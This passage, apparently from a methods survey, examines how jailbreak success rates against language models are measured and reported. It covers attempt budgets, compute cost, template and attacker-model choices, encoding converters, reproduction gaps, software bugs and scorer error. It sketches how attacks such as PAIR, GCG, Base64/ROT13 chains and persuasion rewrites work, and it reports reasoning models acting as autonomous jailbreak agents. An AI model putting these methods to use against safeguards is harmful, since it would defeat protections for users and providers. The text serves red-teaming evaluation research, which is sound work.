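where $K_i$ is the number of target calls after the first and $N$ is the maximum. A success on the first call scores 1, and a success that used the whole budget scores 0.8. For PAIR, this lowers the rates on three models from 17%, 31% and 60% to 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%. Each new figure is exactly 0.8 times the old one, so every successful goal must have received the full penalty. The paper defines an attack as stopping at its first success, but it also reports that PAIR used all 20 iterations. As a result, a goal that succeeded on the second iteration looks as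 costly as one that succeeded on the twentieth. Recording the position of the first success separately from the number of responses drawn would prevent this.

Average call counts also depend on the call limit. He and colleagues report that, with a limit of 100 target calls per goal, TAP used an average of 16.2 on Llama 3.1 8B and Best-of-N used 27.4. A goal on which the attack never succeeds counts as 100 calls in these averages, so a different limit would change both figures even if each attack behaved the same way.

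Failed calls need a separate counting rule. He et al. count every response the target generates, including refusals, blocked responses, unsuccessful generations and responses from an attack's warm-up phase. Ten responses returned in one batch count as ten. They separately log calls to the attacker model and to any scorer that guides the search. Without a rule for counting failed calls, software that automatically retries a blocked request gives the attack extra, uncounted attempts. A retry after a dropped connection may be harmless, so the log should include the reason for each retry.

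Leaving out failed cases changes the denominator. Menon and Cheng tested PAP, which rewrites a request to make it more persuasive, and excluded requests when the rewriting step kept producing an empty prompt. On the model Zephyr-7B, they report 60.82% for PAP and 60.00% for another attack, PAIR. The PAP figure matches 59 successes out of 97 requests, from a full set of 100. Counting the three missing requests as failures would give PAP 59% and put PAIR ahead. A gap this small is weak evidence of which attack is better, but the paper describes PAP as more effective on that model.

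### Equal attempts, unequal computation

Two attacks that draw the same number of responses can require very different amounts of work. GCG may draw only one response per goal, but it first runs hundreds of steps to test candidate suffixes on the target. This could be recorded as one attempt if only the final response is counted, or as hundreds if each step is counted.

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure this work in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Processing $L$ tokens with a model of $N$ parameters takes roughly $2NL$ of them. A template attack requires the target to write a response and the scorer to read it. PAIR adds a call to the attacker model. In their version of GCG, each step also computes a gradient and tests 128 candidate suffixes, which together cost about as much as 131 passes through the target:

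$$c_{\mathrm{GCG}} = 131\cdot 2N_M L_{\mathrm{opt}} + 2N_M L_{\mathrm{gen}} + 2N_J L_J.$$

Here $N_M$ and $N_J$ are the parameter counts of the target and the scorer, and $L_{\mathrm{opt}}$, $L_{\mathrm{gen}}$ and $L_J$ are the lengths of the request plus suffix, the response, and the scorer's input. For a target with 7 billion parameters, a 100-token request and suffix, and a 250-token response, the search part of one step takes about 183 trillion operations (183 TFLOPs), and writing the response takes 3.5 trillion.

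The study gave three attacks up to ten steps per goal on HarmBench. These are its results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Attack | Success within ten steps | Average TFLOPs per goal to reach 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| JailBroken (random choice from eight templates) | 94% | 22.8 |
| PAIR | 97% | 38.9 |
| GCG | 73% | 399.7 |

By this measure, GCG needed about 18 times as much computation as the template attack to succeed on half the goals. But the reported totals are hard to reconcile with the formula. The scorer has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens per response, so scoring one response should take around 32 TFLOPs, more than the 22.8 reported for the entire template attack. The totals may omit some of the scoring work, and including it would narrow the ratio. Readers could check this if the study's logs gave the number of tokens each model processed.

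He et al. prefer to count target calls. Developers of closed models rarely disclose how much computation a response takes, but anyone can count the responses. Each call also gives the provider another chance to notice the attack and suspend the account. Ehghaghi et al. object that a limit on calls doesn't account for how much computation each attack uses.

The better measure depends on what limits the attacker. ReNeLLM, another attack in He and colleagues' comparison, averaged only 3.9 target calls per goal, but could use its attacker model to rewrite a prompt up to ten times before sending it. That suits an attacker worried about detection better than one short of computing power. Separate counts for each component cover both cases, and readers can combine them later.

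### Fields to record

The entries below describe an invented run of PAIR on 100 goals.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Attempt budget and unit | 9 target responses per goal |
| Arrangement | 3 parallel streams, up to 3 rounds each, 1 response per prompt |
| Sampling settings for each response | Temperature 0.8 throughout |
| Stopping rule | Stop all streams when the search scorer passes a response |
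| Outcome of the search for each goal | Goal 12: 5 responses drawn, first success at response 5, stopped by scorer |
| Final selection and aggregation rule | Final scorer grades every saved response; any success counts |
| Failed calls and retries | Goal 31: 1 blocked response, counted as an attempt; 1 timeout with no response, retried and not counted |
| Excluded goals | None; denominator is 100 |
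| Work by component | Calls and tokens for the target, attacker model and each scorer; no gradient steps |
| Matched baseline | Unmodified request, 9 responses at the same settings |

Reports of search outcomes should include the full trace, labeled by stream. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not document a full trace for each request, so readers cannot tell how many of the rewriting attack's original successes needed more than the first of its five streams.

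## How much do the attacker model, templates, converters and code change a success rate?

Two runs of PAIR with the same goals, target, scorer and attempt budget can still produce very different success rates, because they can differ in how the attack writes its prompts and in the software that carries it out.

### Templates

PAIR comes with three templates, which tell the attacker model to persuade the target through role-play, logical argument or the endorsement of an authority. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran each template separately on 100 HarmBench goals, with one, two or three rounds of revision in a single stream. Against Mistral-7B, they got these success rates:

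| Template | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 19% | 42% | 53% |
| Logical appeal | 17% | 31% | 55% |
| Authority endorsement | 24% | 47% | 69% |
| At least one of the three | 48% | 75% | 88% |

Much of the spread comes from the number of rounds, which is part of the attempt budget. But when every template gets three rounds, the success rate still ranges from 53% to 69%, depending only on the template.

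Maple and colleagues propose two measures to report alongside the best result. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) shows how far the best variant is above the average one:

$$\mathrm{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}.$$

The VSM equals 0 if every variant does equally well, and approaches 1 if one variant works and the rest fail. For PAIR on Mistral-7B, the best of the nine variants had a success rate of 69% and the mean was 39.7%, so the VSM is (69 − 39.7)/69, or 0.425. On a second target, Qwen3-0.6B, the best was 75%, the mean was 51.6% and the VSM was 0.312.

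Union Coverage is the share of goals on which at least one variant succeeds. If $S(v)$ is the set of goals that variant $v$ achieves and $n$ is the number of goals, then

$$\mathrm{UC} = \frac{1}{n}\Big|\bigcup_v S(v)\Big|.$$

On Mistral-7B, PAIR achieved 88 of the 100 goals with at least one variant, so someone who tested only the best variant would have missed 19 of them.

Maple and colleagues conclude that the templates complement each other, but the combined templates also had more attempts. The best variant drew up to three responses per goal, and the three templates together drew up to nine. If success with each template were independent of success with the others, at least one would succeed on 1 − (0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31) of the goals, or about 93%. The observed 88% is slightly lower. The improvement over the best variant could therefore occur even if the templates didn't suit different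 kinds of goals, and three runs of the authority template might have produced a similar improvement.

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), who introduced PAIR in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, normally ran all three templates in separate streams and counted a success in any of them, so their main result against Vicuna-13B, also 88%, already combines the three. When they tested the templates separately, role-play achieved 82 goals, against 88 for all three together, and authority endorsement was usually the least effective. Maple and colleagues found authority endorsement the most effective on both of their targets. The two studies used different attacker models, targets, goals and scorers, so it is unclear why the order reversed. But anyone who chose role-play because of the original paper would have measured 53% on Mistral-7B instead of 69%.

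Smaller edits also change the success rate. When Chao and colleagues removed the worked examples from the attacker model's instructions, success against Vicuna fell from 93% to 76%. Removing the request to assess each attempt before improving it instead lowered the rate to 87%. The second drop is hard to interpret because the same attacker, with the full instructions, reached only 88% against Vicuna in another of the paper's experiments. Maple and colleagues also cite CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task. Its success rate on Claude 2 was 24% with tasks in Python and 74% with tasks in Go.

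### Which variants belong in the average?

Maple and colleagues ran the same analysis on bijection learning, an attack that uses examples to teach the target a substitute alphabet and then sends the request in that alphabet. They tried 36 settings, pairing each of six scrambling levels with each of six example counts, and sampled one response per goal at each setting.

| Target | Best setting | Mean of 36 | Any setting | VSM |
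|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% | 0.803 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% | 0.864 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% | 0.842 |

The best result on Mistral-7B, 81%, is about five times the mean, but it came from a setting with no encoding. The scrambling setting is the number of letters that stay the same, and at its highest value, 26, the "encoded" request is in ordinary English. All three targets had their best result at that value. Among the 30 settings that changed any letters, the highest success rate was 28% on Mistral-7B, 4% on Qwen3-0.6B and 8% on Llama 3.1 8B. The plain request without any examples would be a useful baseline.

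This also shows that the VSM depends on which variants the researchers list, which is its main weakness. If they had listed only the six settings with unchanged letters, the mean on Mistral-7B would have been 65.7% and the VSM about 0.19 instead of 0.80. For PAIR, listing only the three variants with three rounds lowers the VSM from 0.425 to 0.145. There is a good case for listing only those three, since a tester who can run three rounds has little reason to stop after one. Researchers could also raise the VSM of a rival's attack by adding settings that nobody would use.

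Union Coverage also depends on the list, because adding a variant can raise it but never lower it. With 36 settings, it reflects 36 attempts per goal, while the result for the best setting reflects only one. Six attempts with unscrambled letters covered 95% of the goals on Mistral-7B.

Maple and colleagues accept that nobody can test every variant of an attack with many settings. They ask researchers to list the variants they ran and report the result of each. This is more useful than either summary number because a reader who disagrees with the list can drop some variants and recalculate. Recalculating Union Coverage also requires the outcome for each goal, because the rates alone do not show which successes overlap.

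They agree that testers should report the best variant's result, but question the argument that it is the one that matters because an attacker will use that variant. They point out that a real attacker can try several variants on the same goal, and doesn't know in advance which will be best. Picking the highest of 36 results on the same 100 goals tends to overstate the attack's success rate, because the highest result is usually partly due to luck. Testers can avoid this by choosing the variant on one set of goals and measuring it on another.

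Some papers already report more than one of these figures. *AB jailbreaking*, which describes an attack that writes several prompts for each goal, reports average success rates of 93% by goal and 55.7% by prompt variant.

### The attacker model

The clearest evidence on attacker models comes from experiments that change only the attacker. Chao and colleagues did this for PAIR, with Vicuna-13B as the target and up to 90 responses per goal. The success rate was 88% with Mixtral as the attacker, 78% with Vicuna and 69% with GPT-3.5. They suggest that GPT-3.5 did worst partly because its safety training made it less likely to produce attacks and because it was harder to keep its output in the required format.

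*Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) reports a much larger difference. Four reasoning models received the same instructions, and each held ten-turn conversations with nine target models, covering 70 harmful requests. Three judge models rated the responses from 0 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, were also targets, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was also an attacker.

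DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%. These percentages correspond to 63, 61, 50 and 9 of the 70 requests, so a request apparently counted if the attacker succeeded against at least one of the nine targets. The rates for individual targets would be lower.

Qwen3 scored low as an attacker because it often revealed its planned tactics to the target, and sometimes mixed up its role and tried to prevent the attack. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini tended to stop once they had obtained a harmful answer, whereas Grok kept prompting for more. As a result, Grok had a higher average harm score over the whole conversation than DeepSeek-R1 (2.19 against 1.85), although DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on more of the requests. The ranking of attackers therefore depends on whether the aggregation rule uses the highest score or the average.

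General ability explains some of the variation in success rates between attacker models. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs with four attacks, including PAIR and TAP. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with a rank correlation above 0.84. Success fell quickly once the target scored higher than the attacker. A new target can therefore look safer when tested with an old attacker model than with a newer one.

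Panfilov and colleagues wanted to measure ability without interference from refusals, so they first fine-tuned their 22 attacker models to remove their safety training. As a side effect, some models began to answer the harmful request themselves instead of trying to get the target to answer it, and the team had to correct this with further training on ordinary instructions. The final version of Qwen2.5-72B scored about the same as the original on MMLU-Pro but 18 points lower on a test of following instructions. A record of the attacker therefore needs the modified weights, or at least the training data and settings that produced them, as well as the model's published name.

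The same team varied the model that gives the attacker feedback during PAIR. For two fixed attackers, this made little difference to the share of goals for which at least one of 25 prompts worked. A more capable feedback model did help when the attack could submit only its top-ranked prompt.

More capable models are not always better attackers. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026), eight models wrote misleading or difficult questions about 500 short passages. An attack succeeded if the target's answer contradicted the passage or added unsupported claims. Depending on the attacker, the success rate ranged from 2.5% to 10.3% against Llama 3.1 8B and from 1.7% to 13.0% against the 70B version. Phi-3.5-mini, one of the smaller attackers, had the highest rate against both targets. Its lead was clear against the 70B version, but against the 8B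 version its 95% confidence interval slightly overlapped with that of the runner-up, Phi-3.5-MoE. The attackers wrote their questions without seeing any responses, and the study measured unfaithful answers instead of harmful ones, so neither the rates nor the ranking should be expected to carry over to jailbreaks.

Other comparisons change the attacker together with something else. *AB jailbreaking* reports 99% success on one of its four benchmarks and attributes this to the larger commercial model that wrote the prompts for that benchmark. Because the benchmark and the attacker both changed, the result does not show how much the larger model contributed.

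A record should give the exact version of the attacker model, its full instructions and its sampling settings. Chao and colleagues ran their attackers at temperature 1 with top-p 0.9 and their targets at temperature 0, so a single "temperature" field would not show which model it applied to.

The record should also include the attacker's refusals. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), which describes an attack that plans long conversations, most of the instruction-tuned models tested as attackers refused the task. Some returned a refusal that the software could not parse. Others filled in every required field but never attempted a jailbreak, so the log contained a long, normal-looking conversation.

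Suppose an attacker model achieves 30 of 100 goals and refuses to write a prompt for another 40. The success rate is 30% over all goals and 50% over the 60 it attacked. The first rate measures how well the whole setup works. The second is a better measure of the target's resistance, though the attacker may have refused the most harmful goals, which could also be the hardest. Readers can calculate both rates if the log records each refusal, unreadable output and retry, and what the software did when it stopped retrying. Without those entries, readers may mistake the 40 refusals for attacks that the target resisted.

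### Converter chains

Converters can change a prompt completely, and their order matters. Base64 rewrites text using 64 letters, digits and symbols, and ROT13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Applied to the word "hello", they give:

| Order | After the first step | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Base64, then ROT13 | aGVsbG8= | nTIfoT8= |
| ROT13, then Base64 | uryyb | dXJ5eWI= |

Applying Base64 and then ROT13 gives the same kind of string as applying them in the reverse order, but a target has to undo the steps in a different order to read each one. A record that lists "Base64 and ROT13" without an order therefore doesn't identify the prompt. The record must also keep repeated steps, since applying ROT13 twice restores the original text. The exact input matters too, because Base64 encodes "hello" as aGVsbG8= but gives aGVsbG8K if an invisible line break follows the word. A converter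 that runs before the software inserts the goal into a template changes only the goal, while one that runs afterwards changes the whole prompt.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a red-team assessment in which the success rate for the model Llama Scout was 80% with no converter, 75% with Base64 and 100% with a role-play wrapper. The assessment combined several kinds of attack, so these differences may partly reflect which attacks and goals were used with each converter. To measure a converter's effect, testers would have to send the same prompts with and without it.

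Base64 and ROT13 always give the same output for the same input, so anyone with the original text and the ordered list of converters can rebuild the prompt. If a converter makes random changes, such as swapping letters or capitalizing some of them, they also need the random seed and the version of the code that uses that seed. Saving the converted output is simpler and more reliable.

Saving a translation service's output is essential because the provider can update its model without changing the service's name, and the same sentence may then be translated differently. Even a small difference can matter if it makes a word milder or loses its meaning. For the low-resource-language attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested, a faithful record would include both the request and the response, each before and after translation. Without the untranslated response, nobody could tell whether the target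 gave a vague answer or the translation made it vague.

A paraphraser based on a language model samples its output, so it may produce a different prompt each time. It may also drop the harmful part of the request or refuse to rewrite it. Its model version, instructions and settings are worth recording for the same reasons as the attacker model's, but they only let a tester generate similar prompts. To send the same prompts to another target, a tester needs the saved text. A hash of the converter list (a short fingerprint of its contents) can confirm that two runs planned the same steps, but it can't recover the paraphrased prompts.

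### Rebuilding attacks from their papers

Even when a paper describes all these choices, another team's code may implement them differently. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns attack papers into working code. One AI agent plans the implementation, a second writes it and a third checks it against the plan. The team reproduced 30 attacks, using the official code as a reference for 22 of them, and matched the original target, goals, settings and scorer as closely as they could.

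On average, the reproduced success rates were 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. This sounds almost perfect, but large errors in opposite directions cancel out. Thirteen of the 30 results were within 2 points of the original, five were between 2 and 5 points away, six were between 5 and 10 points away, and six differed by more than 10:

| Attack | How it works | Published | Reproduced | Gap |
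|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | Masks key words and has the target fill in a wiki-style text | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 |
| SATA-ELP | Also hides key words, within a different simple task | 48.0% | 64.4% | +16.4 |
| JailExpert | Selects and combines several attack strategies | 76.0% | 90.0% | +14.0 |
| ReNeLLM | Rewrites the request and places it in a scenario | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 |
| SCP | Wraps the request in a harmless-looking context | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 |
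| ISA | Rewords the request to disguise its intent | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 |

The average absolute gap is 5.9 points. The paper gives 5.7, but three of its listed gaps do not match the success rates beside them. QueryAttack's rate, for example, rises from 82.2% to 84.0%, but the paper lists the difference as 1.2.

If a reproduction fell more than 10 points short, another agent looked for mistakes and tried to fix them, but results more than 10 points too high did not get this second check. The extra work narrowed the average gap for six attacks from −16.2 to −7.6 points. This raised the average gap across all 30 attacks by about 1.7 points, from roughly −1.5 to +0.26.

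These gaps reflect more than differences in code. The team sometimes had to replace the original scorer, including human graders, with GPT-4o. Commercial targets may have changed since the original experiments, and chance also contributes. For instance, an 80% success rate measured on 50 goals has a standard error of nearly 6 points. Still, a typical gap of this size is reason to be cautious when a paper claims that its attack beats a reimplemented rival by 5 points.

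Fang and colleagues also rebuilt five attacks twice, first from the papers alone and then with the official code as well. The average success rate rose from 66.5% to 86.3%. The gain was about 5 points for two fairly simple attacks, but almost 49 points for GTA, a multi-turn attack with much more supporting code. The code supplied details that the papers left out, such as default settings, longer role descriptions and strict output formats.

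But a stronger attack isn't necessarily a more faithful reproduction. The published average for these five attacks was 77.0%. The versions based on papers alone averaged about 10 points below that, and the versions with code about 9 points above it. For SATA-ELP, the version without code (54.3%) was closer to the published 48.0% than the version with code (64.4%). Fang and colleagues attribute the high result for SATA-MLM partly to stronger retries, which can give an attack more chances than the original had. A team that improves an attack while reproducing it should record each change, so that readers don't mistake the new result for a check of the old one.

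Small differences between two versions may explain the low result for ISA. The agents found that the main logic already matched the official code, and Fang and colleagues think the remaining gap came from details such as message formatting and the default limit on response length. They also describe ISA as sensitive to the quality of its rewritten requests, which is another reason to save a paraphraser's output. With the original rewrites, they could have tested whether the problem arose before or after the rewriting step.

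An attack's name may also refer to more than one method. The original PAP used a specially trained attacker model to make requests more persuasive. HarmBench's code for PAP needs no such model, and Panfilov and colleagues used it to try 25 persuasion strategies chosen at random from a list of 40. A record should therefore identify the code's source and exact revision, and state whether it is the original, a reimplementation or a modified copy.

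### Faults in attack software

Some differences between implementations are bugs. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which introduces a toolbox for testing language models, documents several bugs in widely used software. It reports that correcting faults in how the software prepared text for the target raised GCG's success rate against Llama 2 7B by up to 28%, with the same attack, model and goals. It doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase.

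One fault arises because GCG searches for a suffix by changing individual tokens, whereas a user of an ordinary chat service can only send text, which the service then tokenizes. Suppose a request ends in "water" and the suffix starts with "melon". The search may treat these as two tokens, while the service may encode "watermelon" as one. The target would then receive a different sequence from the one the search tested, and the attack might fail.

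To check whether a suffix could be produced by typing text, older software converted only the suffix to text and back, which misses changes where the suffix meets the surrounding text. AdversariaLLM checks the whole conversation. In 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, it rejected 56.4% of the candidates, compared with 54.7% for an existing tool. The average difference is small, but it affected 94% of the runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older check could not be produced by typing text.

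Other faults involve the chat template, the fixed formatting that marks where each message begins and ends. It is separate from an attack template. The developers found formats that differed from the model makers' specifications, and end-of-message tokens that were missing or incorrect. A target may respond differently to badly formatted input than it would in normal use. Some chat templates also insert the current date, so rerunning an evaluation a week later can change the prompt even if no file has changed.

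Processing several prompts in one batch, which software often does to save time, can also change the responses. Prompts of different lengths are padded to fit. In principle, a model that always picks its most likely next token should give the same response whether a prompt is batched or run alone. With the standard function and Llama 3.1 8B, only 19% of the 256-token responses tested matched. AdversariaLLM's replacement raised this to 71%. Across six models, the matching text at the start of each response was on average about twice as long with the replacement, although it was shorter for one of them, Phi-3-mini. Batch size and the version of the generation code therefore belong in the record even at temperature 0.

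To make such faults easier to find, AdversariaLLM saves every token sent to the target at each step, including those from the system message and the chat template. A reader can then see an inserted date or a wrong end-of-message token without reconstructing the software environment. Testers can save these tokens for models they run themselves, but a company's hosted model usually accepts only messages and does not reveal the full token sequence. The closest equivalent for hosted models is to save each message exactly as the software sent it, after all templates and converters have run.

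## How much does the scorer change a success rate?

Two teams can send the same prompts, receive the same responses and still report very different success rates if they use different scorers.

### Kinds of scorer

Keyword matching is the simplest method. The software searches each response for refusal phrases from a fixed list and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. This takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same text, but it doesn't check whether the response answers the request.

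A trained classifier learns from labeled examples. The HarmBench classifier, for instance, is a version of Llama 2 13B that takes a description of the forbidden behavior and a response, and predicts whether the response is an example of that behavior. Moderation classifiers detect harmful content in general. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) points out that they may flag a toxic response that ignores the request, or miss a harmful answer written in neutral language.

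A general-purpose language model can also score responses if it is given written instructions, called a rubric. Following the rubric, the model may give one overall verdict, as in the benchmark JailbreakBench, or several separate judgments. JADES, a more elaborate scorer, splits the request into weighted sub-questions and grades the part of the response that answers each one.

Researchers usually check the other methods against human labels, but those labels also depend on the instructions people receive. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had five people rate each response from 1 to 5 and took the median. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, used a 1-to-5 scale of compliance and told labelers to ignore technical accuracy, so malicious code that fails to run could count as a success.

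### The StrongREJECT score

Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT to measure how much useful help a response gives. They report the average score on a scale from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully specific and convincing answer. Other researchers choose a threshold and report the share of goals that score above it.

Suppose five goals score 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.625 and 1. The average is 0.525. The success rate is 40% if a goal must score above 0.5 to count as a success, and 80% if a score of exactly 0.5 is enough.

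This ambiguity may have affected a published result. Nguyen and colleagues say they count scores above 0.5 as successes. For the low-resource-language attack on Vicuna, they report 3 successes in 50 goals and an average score of 0.035, so the 50 scores total 1.75. But possible scores rise in steps of 0.125, so each success would score at least 0.625, and three would total at least 1.875. Either they counted a score of 0.5 or lower as a success, or one of the published figures is wrong; the original ratings would show which.

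The name "StrongREJECT" also refers to several scorers. Souly and colleagues ran the rubric on GPT-4o-mini, Nguyen and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-30B, and Mu used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with its refusals removed. Schwinn and colleagues used a small model that Souly's team had trained to imitate the rubric's scores. Checking one version doesn't show that the others are accurate. JudgeZoo, *AdversariaLLM*'s companion package, implements 13 published scorers and warns users when their settings differ from the published ones.

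Souly and colleagues compared scorers with human ratings of 1,361 responses, covering 17 jailbreak methods and four target models. The table gives each scorer's average error on a scale from 0 to 1, and how closely its ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking (1 is a perfect match, and −1 is the reverse order).

| Scorer | Average error | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
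| Keyword matching | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| PAIR's scoring instructions | +0.152 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, trained version | −0.023 | 0.900 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric version | +0.012 | 0.846 |

The team tested its own scorer, StrongREJECT, on requests from its own benchmark, which may have helped the scorer. The keyword-matching result is harder to explain this way. Keyword matching partly reversed the human ranking, so it did more than add a constant amount to every score.

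One reason the scorer changes the success rate is that jailbreaks can make the target's answers worse. Souly and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts on Dolphin, a model without safety training that rarely refuses, so differences in its scores mostly reflected the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to lower Dolphin's scores. Keyword matching counts an answer as a success if it doesn't contain a refusal, even if the jailbreak made the answer worse.

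### One attack, three success rates

Nguyen and colleagues found an extreme case of this. They tested the low-resource-language attack with 50 goals on each of three target models, or 150 cases.

| Scorer | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 144 of 150 | 96.0% |
| Trained classifier | 94 of 150 | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT rubric | 4 of 150 | 2.7% |

The attack ranked first of eight under the first two scorers and last under the third. When the team read the 50 final responses from Vicuna, the target, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, apparently because Vicuna had treated translation as the task. For example, when asked for a letter making false accusations to someone's employer, it returned a garbled version of the request.

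A response like this contains no refusal phrase, so it passes keyword matching. Under the StrongREJECT rubric, a response with no relevant or specific help counts as a refusal. The trained classifier was less reliable here. It passed 40 of the 50 Vicuna responses, but only 19 of the 50 did more than translate, so at least 21 of those it passed merely repeated the request.

The classifier was stricter than the rubric on some attacks. It counted no successes for DeepInception in 150 cases, while the rubric counted 56 (37.3%). For PAP, the persuasion attack, the success rate was 6.7% with the classifier and 52.7% with the rubric. No fixed adjustment could convert one scorer's results into the other's.

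The success rates being compared also depend on how each method handled attacks that produced several responses. The classifier graded one response chosen by a separate model, keyword matching accepted a success in any response, and the rubric's rate used the highest score. The study had no human labels for individual responses, so it can't show which scorer was right except in obvious cases such as the repeated requests.

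### How scoring errors change the rate

Researchers can estimate the effect of scoring errors if they know how often the scorer passes harmful and harmless responses. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it passes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it passes. Let $a$ be the true success rate, with one response per goal. A share $a$ of responses are harmful, and the scorer passes TPR of them. The other $1-a$ are harmless, and it passes FPR of those. The expected success rate is therefore

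$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot a + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-a).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally vulnerable systems can appear different even if the scorer is equally accurate on both. Suppose each system gives 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR and FPR | 0.76 and 0.16 | 0.90 and 0.30 |
| Harmful responses passed | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
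| Harmless responses passed | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

The 14-point gap comes entirely from the scorer. If its error rates are known, solving the formula for $a$ removes the gap:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 for System A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 for System B.

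The correction requires error rates measured on the same kind of target and attack, and small samples make it imprecise. With 100 labeled harmless responses, an FPR of 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, which alone adds nearly 4 points of uncertainty to System B's corrected rate. The imprecision grows as TPR and FPR get closer. If they were 55% and 45%, an error of one point in the reported success rate would change the corrected rate by 10 points.

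A scorer's errors can vary by target system. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based scorer gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT-based scorer gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order. Errors can also vary by attack. For example, attacks that add nonsense characters may produce more incoherent responses that a scorer wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the scorer's performance separately for each target and attack.

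### How accurate are current scorers?

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four scorers with majority human labels on 596 responses from HarmBench. The published figures imply that people judged about 270 of the responses (45%) harmful, and readers can use the same figures to calculate the success rate each scorer would report. Recall is another name for the TPR, and precision is the share of passed responses that are harmful.

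| Scorer | Precision | Recall | Implied success rate | Rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with a rubric | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a rubric | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with a rubric | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% | 3% |

Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the scorer's precision, as in the last column. This removes the false positives and leaves TPR × $a$, the share of responses that the scorer correctly flagged as harmful. It works well for the HarmBench classifier, which misses few harmful responses, but it can't account for those that the two Qwen models missed. The formula with both error rates can account for them in principle, but its estimate would be very imprecise with recall this low.

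The three models in Gao's test were small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so the low recall may not apply to model scorers in general. Scorers did much better in Mu's test, where five ran on the same 27-billion-parameter model and the HarmBench classifier ran separately. On 400 labeled responses, JADES agreed with people 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. JADES also had the lowest FPR, at 5.8%. JADES's developers had built this dataset, but JADES also did best on a second one, with 95.2% agreement.

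A scorer can agree with people on most responses and still misidentify many of the successes. On Mu's second dataset, people judged 73 of 330 responses successful, and JailbreakBench's rubric matched their judgments 85.5% of the time. Mu's other figures imply that the rubric passed 85 responses, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. Its success rate would have been 25.8%, not far from the human figure of 22.1%, partly because the missed successes offset most of the wrong passes.

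### When an attack selects the scorer's mistakes

Schwinn and colleagues were much more pessimistic, concluding that scorers do little better than chance when they assess attacks. They ran five methods, including unmodified requests, PAIR and Best-of-N, on 100 HarmBench requests and four target models. They then collected 6,642 human labels and tested four other scorers, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta.

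The main comparison used a balanced set in which half the responses were harmful, so guessing would be right half the time. On responses to unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier was right only 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time for a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold for calling a response harmful wouldn't have helped much. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses, the scorer JailJudge gave a random harmful response a higher score than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where 50% is chance.

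Combining scorers didn't solve the problem either, because they made many of the same mistakes. On some requests, the scorers almost all agreed but were mostly wrong.

How the team chose responses explains much of the difference from Mu's and Gao's results. People labeled only responses that the trained version of StrongREJECT had already marked as harmful, so at least one scorer had misjudged every harmless response in the data. Removing refusals is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Mu's second dataset also excludes them and the best scorers still did well there. The coin-flip result is therefore more relevant to the responses that an attack returns as successes after a long search, and doesn't describe how scorers perform on ordinary responses.

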